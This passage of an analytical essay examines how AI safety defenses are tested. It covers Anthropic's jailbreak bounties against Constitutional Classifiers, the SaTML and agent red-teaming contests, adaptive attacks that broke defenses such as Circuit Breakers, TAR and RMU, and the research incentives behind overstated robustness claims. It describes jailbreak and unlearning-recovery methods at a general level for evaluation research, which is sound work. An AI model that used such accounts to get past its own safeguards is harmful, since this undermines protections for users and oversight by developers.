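Participants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the older design took an average of 27 hours each to find. The design had survived thousands of hours of testing as a very strict prototype, but once Anthropic had tuned it for ordinary use, a skilled person could break it in a few days.

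Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but it also faced the fewest queries. If it were as easy to break as the older design, its 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none and about a one-in-three chance of no universal jailbreak. These calculations assume that discoveries are independent and occur at a steady rate, and they ignore changes to the rewards and questions between campaigns. The final system is probably better than the older design, but the test can't show that it is better than the two-stage system.

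The reduction in computation is more certain, although the paper's choice of baseline makes it look larger. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any system in the table. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper also compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own re-test of the older design found 0.073%.

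According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore depends on who tested the system and how hard they tried. The final system's zero comes from about 1,736 hours of attacks, less than half the effort that went into the public demonstration.

The American and British governments' AI testing institutes have tested the classifiers too. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each examined several versions before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4. In 2026, UK AISI announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, though some safeguards now take more time and expertise to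 break. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that, according to UK AISI, protection varies between companies.

### Two contests in which every target fell

Organizers can also run such tests when no product of their own is being tested. At SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security, teams built defenses to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret, then attacked one another's defenses. The organizers accepted 44 of the 72 defenses submitted, after checking that the chatbots could still answer ordinary questions (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024).

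A larger contest in March and April 2025 tested AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Gray Swan AI, the company behind Cygnet, ran the contest on its own platform. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

| | SaTML 2024 | Agent contest 2025 |
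|---|---|---|
| Targets | 44 defenses | 22 models |
| Entrants | 163 registered teams | Almost 2,000 people |
| Attempts | 137,063 chats | About 1.8 million |
| Successful attempts | 5,461 | Over 62,000 |
| Targets never broken | 0 | 0 |

Only about 3% to 4% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but every target was broken at least once, which is unsurprising with so many attackers. The SaTML organizers ranked defenses by how many teams had broken them, which is more informative than whether any team had. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 extracted at least one secret.

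The SaTML result is weak evidence about better-resourced defenses. Teams could write only 512 characters for each part of a defense, and they were protecting GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which were weak by later standards. But success was easy to check, because an attacker either submitted the right secret or didn't. In the agent contest, an AI system made the first judgment and government experts heard appeals.

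The agent contest also compared models by the share of user sessions that ended in a successful attack. Claude models had the lowest rates. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its rate because participants had already practiced for weeks.

### What the prizes and rules leave out

The private bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of effort, and the demonstration paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour. Both rates are low for skilled security work, and participants had no guarantee of earning anything. The agent contest's $171,800 prize pool came to less than $3 per successful attack. Larger prizes might attract better attackers or persuade the same ones to keep going. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants could be paid for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

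Deadlines matter as well. If the public demonstration had lasted five days instead of seven, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had got through.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the success criterion, arguing that a jailbreak would still reveal a worrying gap if it worked on only some of the questions. Requiring an answer to every question also means that a single well-protected question could prevent any report from counting as universal. In the private bounty, only four reports answered the most resistant question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

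Anthropic's argument about people who need help with many steps is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, but a weaker reason to make them the headline result, since an attacker with some expertise might need only one or two answers. A graded scale would deal with both concerns. Anthropic adopted one in July 2026 for a bounty on jailbreaks that help with hacking. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, says the scale takes into account how easily others could discover and automate a jailbreak, and how many kinds of request it works on.

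Who takes part can bias the result in either direction. Anthropic chose people for the private bounty partly for their experience, which should have made the test harder, but also for their ethical judgment. Real attackers may have more time, money or patience. Experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage system, which shows that a limited pool of testers can miss successful attacks.

Anthropic also wrote the questions, designed the grader and decided which of the four winners in the demonstration had a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the goal was to "test and validate" the classifiers, an odd description of a search for failures. But Anthropic published the criterion, the failures and the problems with its grader, so outsiders can disagree with its verdicts.

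### A different incentive, or another number to beat

A bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for flaws in a defense. A public test also makes a bad result hard to hide, particularly if the developer has promised in advance to announce any successful attacks, as Anthropic did. In this respect it resembles preregistration. But the developer still benefits if no attack succeeds, and it sets most of the rules that determine how likely that is.

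Contests can also reward priority directly. For most of the SaTML contest, a team's score for breaking a defense was

(1050 − 50c + b) × 0.85ⁿ,

where c is the number of chats it used, n is the number of teams that had broken the defense, and b is a bonus of 200 points for the first team, 100 for the second and 50 for the third. If two teams each used three chats, the first would score about 795 and the second about 723, or 9% less. The penalty for coming second was therefore mild. Haste also does less harm here than in structural biology, since a rushed attack that fails to recover the secret earns nothing.

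The agent contest offered prizes for the first break, speed and the number of breaks. Paying for quantity may encourage people to reuse one method wherever it works instead of looking for new weaknesses. The contest's data contain groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded across several models and settings, but it's unclear from the data whether the prizes were the reason.

Developers could next compete on the number of hours testers spend without finding a universal jailbreak. A developer can easily raise that number without making the test any harder, because a thousand hours from beginners count the same as a thousand from experts. Anthropic excluded people who had barely used the system from its count of active participants, but no simple rule can adjust for skill.

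Other organizations are already using attacks to rank models. Gray Swan AI and its partners selected 4,700 successful attacks from the agent contest for a benchmark. They planned to keep it as a private leaderboard and update it through future contests. Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, and regular updates should slow overfitting, although the test is static between updates. Several companies whose models the benchmark ranks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also sponsored the contest.

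In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked models partly by how many universal jailbreaks its testers could find. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large probably reflects real differences in protection. But expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search, so the counts depend heavily on the skill of the search, and a better search might find jailbreaks where this one found none. The leaderboard also counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, while Anthropic's bounties required an answer to every question. Two developers could therefore both truthfully claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak while using quite different definitions.

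## What the cases share, and whether racing for credit explains it

The table compares nine claims about machine learning systems with what later tests found. Times run from the original claim to the first result against it. The last column shows which of the three recurring faults appeared.

| Claim | Original test | Later result | Time between | Who re-tested | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
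| Nine image defenses resist attackers with full access | The developers' own attacks | Six broken, one partly broken | Under a year | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | Failed re-test |
| Circuit Breakers stops unseen attacks | Ten tests, 3.8% average success | An improved version of one attack reached 100% | 1 month | Schwinn and Geisler | Failed re-test |
| JBShield stops jailbreaks | Nine known attacks, one adaptive | 47 of 100 requests got past the detector | About a year | Derya and Sunar | Overfitting, failed re-test |
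| Twelve defenses stop jailbreaks or prompt injections | Mostly fixed or generic attacks | Over 90% success against most | 3 to about 20 months | Nasr and colleagues | Overfitting, failed re-test |
| TAR resists fine-tuning | 26 attacks on biology knowledge | Small changes to the attacks recovered most of the knowledge | 4 months | Qi and colleagues | Overfitting, failed re-test |
| RMU removes hazardous knowledge | WMDP accuracy and two recovery attempts | All the lost biology accuracy came back | About 6 months | Łucki and colleagues | Failed re-test |
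| TruthfulQA scores measure truthfulness | Human judgments, multiple choice | Surface cues alone matched typical leaderboard scores | Over 3 years | Turner; Namjoo and colleagues | Weak baseline, overfitting |
| A system's refusals are its guardrail's work | Refusals by the whole system | The guardrail's share ranged from 0% to 99% | – | Zhang, Guan and colleagues | Weak baseline |
| Constitutional Classifiers withstands universal jailbreaks | Private bounty on a very strict prototype | Broken in a public test, probably of a less strict version | Weeks | Paid volunteers | Failed re-test |

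The guardrail row describes a common way of reading results, not a claim by a particular developer. Most of the other rows concern well-known methods that somebody chose to attack, so they can't show how often safety claims fail in general.

### Failing on the original terms

The most damaging re-tests did not give the attacker any abilities that the original paper had ruled out. Schwinn and Geisler improved an attack that the Circuit Breakers team had already run. Qi and colleagues got different results from TAR partly by shuffling the training examples. For three of the twelve defenses (RPO, StruQ and Data Sentinel), Nasr and colleagues kept the developers' own test procedure and changed only the attack.

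Other re-tests assumed a stronger attacker. Łucki and colleagues had the weights of the altered model, although RMU was meant for companies that keep their weights private. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the filters' confidence scores and, in one test, a full description of MELON. They defend this with a principle dating to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that designers should expect an attacker to know how the system works. That is reasonable for MELON, whose design is public, but less so for confidence scores, which a company could keep private. If a defense fails only against a stronger attacker, its developer can still claim that it works against weaker ones.

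TruthfulQA's scores were flawed, but the ranking of models stayed mostly the same when Namjoo and colleagues removed the worst items. The flaws would matter little to someone using the benchmark to choose between two very different models, but could badly mislead someone who took the score as a measure of honesty. Rankings don't always hold, though. Cygnet did better than plain Representation Rerouting against automated attacks but worse against human attackers.

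Haste could explain why developers missed a simple change to their own attack. It explains the shortcuts in TruthfulQA less well, because some of them appeared only after other researchers changed the test's format.

### What nobody has measured

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies on evaluating language models and making them safe, and connects many of the problems to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people aim for it. The law covers several mechanisms. For example, choosing the highest of many noisy scores rewards luck, and a competitor might deliberately exploit a flaw in the scoring. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the symptoms alone don't reveal the mechanism. A score that collapses in a re-test looks much the same whether the researchers hurried, didn't know how to attack their own method, or faced a problem that nobody could have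 tested properly.

Hill and Stein could separate some of these explanations because protein projects are comparable, and the archive's records let them identify races, predict a protein's importance and measure quality. Research on safety defenses has none of these four advantages. Developers use different benchmarks and threat models, and the date on a paper doesn't show when the work began. Researchers could perhaps estimate a project's importance in advance, but they would still need a measure of quality. Citations are unsuitable because, as Hill and Stein point out, they also reflect the importance of the topic and the prominence of the author. Performance against a strong adaptive attack would be a better measure, but researchers have tested only a few dozen defenses this way, and the attacks differed.

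Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of machine learning, and Hill and Stein's survey of other fields left out computer science. The evidence that racing for priority causes poor safety claims is therefore indirect.

Some of that evidence shows that researchers feel they are in a race. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study, computing researchers said they posted drafts online before peer review to avoid being scooped. One did it to put "a time stamp on the idea". Another worried that quality had fallen as many people without expertise entered the area. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) calls this early claiming "flag-planting" and reports results consistent with earlier findings that papers posted as drafts get more citations. Authors may be more willing to post their best work early, which would also produce this pattern. Neither study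 measured whether the people who hurried did worse research.

Posting early could even reduce haste later, because a team that has claimed an idea can improve its paper before a conference publishes it. TAR's developers did this when they narrowed their claims and trained new models.

### Checking the predictions from structural biology

If competition for priority explains the omissions, the most contested problems should be the most rushed. Nobody has timed safety projects the way Hill and Stein timed protein structures, but some of the omissions don't look like the result of haste. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri reported a record on WMDP without a recovery test, although the test that had broken RMU had been public for a year. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses whose developers had nearly all made the effort to run adaptive attacks.

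A second prediction is that groups with less need of credit should do better work, but such groups are hard to find in AI safety. Hill and Stein put industry scientists with university scientists because both gain from publishing first, so companies don't clearly qualify. Company defenses haven't clearly done better either. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded in at least 90% of cases against the three company filters (Model Armor, PromptGuard and Protect AI Detector), compared with 71% against PIGuard, the academic one. Anthropic tested its classifiers more thoroughly than most academics test theirs, but it also had far more money and a product to protect, so its example is weak evidence about the effect of credit. Government testing institutes may care less about being first, but they mostly attack defenses that others built.

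The history of image classifiers offers rough evidence that testing can improve without a change in incentives. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of authors who used adaptive attacks rose from almost none to nearly all. Researchers presumably wanted credit just as much in 2020 as in 2017. Better guidance and more demanding reviewers seem to have changed how they tested their defenses, although the defenses still failed.

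Competition for a high score does not always lead to overfitting. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, entrants can check their scores repeatedly on one test set, but a second set that the organizers use only once decides the final ranking. Comparisons of the two rankings across more than a hundred contests gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle's entrants compete openly for rank and often for money, but they know that a test they can't see will decide the result. The developers of a safety defense usually choose the final test themselves. But Kaggle's second test is an ordinary set of data, and nobody is trying to make the entries fail.

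A case from political science shows how errors can concentrate in papers that claim a win. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had shared their complete code and data. Four claimed that machine learning beat logistic regression, an older and simpler method, and those same four were the only ones with errors. If the errors had fallen on four papers at random, the chance of hitting those four would be 1 in 495. The errors were forms of *leakage*, which means that the model had information during training that it shouldn't have had and that helped it on the test. Leakage raises the score, so a paper with leakage is more likely to be able to claim a win, even if its authors worked slowly and feared no rival.

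### Other explanations for the failures

Rando and colleagues give fine-tuning as an example of why worst-case testing is hard. An attacker who fine-tunes a model has more settings to get right than one who alters a picture. The attacker also searches over the model's weights, which often outnumber a picture's pixel values by a thousand to one. Unlearning has become harder to define as well as to test. The term originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples, which exact methods can do in ordinary classifiers. Nobody can mark out "dangerous biology" as precisely, because the same facts appear in many texts and overlap with legitimate knowledge. Given these problems, Rando and colleagues are not surprised that developers overestimated some defenses.

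Some of the checks that researchers leave out take little time or computation, so difficulty can't explain why they leave them out. Schwinn and Geisler's first two changes to the attack on Circuit Breakers needed no extra computation. Calculating a confidence interval for a success rate takes minutes, but Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

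Developers may also be bad at attacking their own work. Some probably lack the skill, since attacking a defense well is a specialty. One researcher, Carlini, co-wrote the re-tests of image defenses in 2017, 2018 and 2020, the critique of TAR and the re-test of October 2025. But lack of skill doesn't explain Circuit Breakers as well, because three of its developers had helped invent the GCG attack.

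Skilled developers may still lack a reason to keep attacking their own defense once it appears to hold. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that researchers who have to publish regularly tend to choose projects that are unlikely to produce negative results. A successful attack on one's own defense is an especially inconvenient negative result. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that "SOTA-hacking", or using questionable practices to get a state-of-the-art score, has sometimes become more rewarding than heeding warnings against it. Both are position papers and neither measured the effect, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

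The incentive to get good scores doesn't depend on having a rival, unlike a race for priority. A developer working alone still needs a good result to publish, and more time gives them more chances to find a favorable setting. Scoop protection might therefore not improve the tests. The re-tests described here are more consistent with a reward for good scores than with a reward for speed, although the two often occur together.

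Nasr and colleagues offer a third explanation, that researchers moved from image models to language models without carrying over their methods. Simple programs that followed the gradient had broken image defenses far more reliably than any person could. Similar attacks worked less well on language models, and many developers used stored prompts or generic attacks instead. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than image research a decade earlier. Computer security had no such setback, because its strongest attacks usually came from people, with software as an aid.

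The shift from image models to language models explains the timing well. Adaptive testing was almost universal among image defenses in 2020 and uncommon among language-model defenses a few years later. But the shift doesn't explain why bad habits lasted after papers had pointed them out, as with WMDP. Researchers can forget a method, but once someone has demonstrated it on the same benchmark, its continued absence probably has more to do with the resources it requires or with what reviewers ask for.

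### Credit for safety benchmarks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about what brings credit in this field. It examined 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, released between November 2022 and November 2024, with 382 other papers on the same topics as a control group. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours, and the team kept the better result.

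Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran as released, which is half of the 24 that had code. Another nine ran after changes, three didn't run, and seven had no code. Code quality did not improve significantly over the two years.

Chu and colleagues measured how widely researchers had adopted each benchmark by its citations per day, excluding self-citations. Adoption was strongly correlated (0.71) with the highest *h-index* among a benchmark's authors. A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each. Benchmarks with runnable code also got more citations than those with no accessible code. Adoption was not significantly correlated with how well the code was written or how actively its authors maintained it.

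Fame may bring more credit than quality, similar to what Merton called the *Matthew effect* in 1968, in which well-known scientists get a disproportionate share of attention. But prominent researchers may also make better benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues say that they couldn't control for scientific quality. Their measures of code quality mostly concern style and maintainability, not whether a benchmark asks the right questions or has answers that anyone could guess from their length.

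The lack of a correlation with code quality is also weak evidence. With 27 code repositories, a correlation must be at least about 0.38 to reach the usual significance threshold, even before correcting for testing many pairs of variables, so the test could easily have missed a modest reward for better code. The result on runnable code is similarly limited, because only three benchmarks had code that wouldn't run. The significant comparison is with benchmarks that had no accessible code, so it may show that researchers value having any code.

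Chu and colleagues did not record who had an idea first or how long each team had worked, so their study can't test the effect of a race. Their data do allow a crude check of whether crowded topics have worse benchmarks. Jailbreaks were the most crowded of the three topics, with 246 of the 382 control papers, compared with 33 on prompt injection. Four of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks ran as released, compared with three of the six on prompt injection. This difference is what we would expect if racing for credit made benchmarks worse, but it would disappear if one more prompt-injection benchmark had needed a fix.

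The study's practical findings matter more for safety scores. Six of the 27 repositories had problems with a widely used OpenAI software library, whose commands changed in a new version. One of the two testers fixed such problems by rewriting the commands, while the other added code to make the old ones work or altered the library itself. Two groups that report using the same benchmark may therefore have run different programs, which is another possible source of error in their baselines. Chu and colleagues partly blame incentives, since peer review and citation counts ignore the quality of code. They also recognize that it is hard to keep up with constant software changes on short-term funding.

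### Credit for breaking a defense

Researchers get credit for setting a record score, and also for showing that one was wrong. The first group to break a famous defense gets a publication, and a second group that breaks it in the same way gets little, so researchers have a reason to check each other's work quickly. Circuit Breakers, TAR and RMU all faced serious criticism within about six months, while structural biologists took about three years on average to produce a better structure of a protein. Machine learning was faster partly because attacking a released model takes much less work than growing a new crystal.

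Those who break defenses have biases too, partly because a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. Suppose researchers attack 20 defenses and break 10. If they publish all 10 successes but only two of the failures, readers will see 10 out of 12 defenses broken, or 83%, when the real figure is 50%. Nobody knows how many failed attacks go unpublished. Papers that test many defenses and report on all of them, as Tramèr and colleagues did, have less of this problem, but the testers still choose which defenses to include.

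Attackers can also choose easy targets. Chu and colleagues found public code for only 44% of their control papers, compared with 87% of the benchmarks. A defense without public code is much harder to attack, so developers who release their code risk a public failure that those who withhold it can avoid. This makes the record of broken defenses hard to interpret, because a defense may be unbroken only because nobody could get its code.

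Re-testers make mistakes too. In *Fabien's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Fabien published a test of Circuit Breakers and later added a correction. He had relied on the automated judge alone, while the developers had also filtered their results by hand, as their paper stated. He was surprised by how well the defended Llama-3 model handled new kinds of harmful request. A reader who saw only the first version would have judged the original paper unfairly.

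Researchers who attack models can also compete for record scores. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay on the ICLR Blogposts site, Rando complains that jailbreak research has become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", referring to the contest in which researchers tried for years to classify pictures more accurately. He says the typical paper takes a known weakness, such as a model's willingness to play a role, and raises the success rate by 5% on models that everybody knew were vulnerable. He adds that researchers still test defenses with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors.

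Rando contrasts this with the *buffer overflow*, a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. After a well-known article explained how to exploit the flaw, security researchers made their reputations with new methods of exploitation and protections against them, rather than writing hundreds of papers on minor variations. He thinks a jailbreak paper at a leading conference should similarly break a defense claimed to be robust, find a new kind of weakness or study a new kind of system.

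Rando offers no count of low-value papers, so his description of the field is an expert's impression. He also reports objections from colleagues. One is that incremental papers train newcomers and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would prefer people to learn on more promising problems. Another is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. He accepts this, and it suggests that appealing to their judgment will have limited effect.

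Rando's advice is compatible with the case for adaptive attacks, since one of his examples of a worthwhile result is a systematic way around Circuit Breakers. It is less helpful when a developer has patched a defense. He sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets past the patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But if the developers claim that the new version works, somebody has to test it. The test helps anyone who relies on the defense, even if it teaches researchers nothing new, but credit for originality gives nobody a reason to run it.

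*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes the field's standards but also reports an argument for tolerating some haste, made by its early readers, that a faster and noisier process may produce more progress than a careful one. Its example is the breakthrough paper on ImageNet, which introduced several techniques at once without testing them separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting might not have been worthwhile. The paper also suggests that the people who invent methods need not be the ones who carefully determine which of them work.

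This division of labor suits safety research reasonably well, because defenders and attackers already specialize, but it works only if the checking comes before anyone depends on the result. An unnecessary technique in an image classifier wastes some computing power, but a company that adopts an untested defense may release a model it would otherwise have held back.
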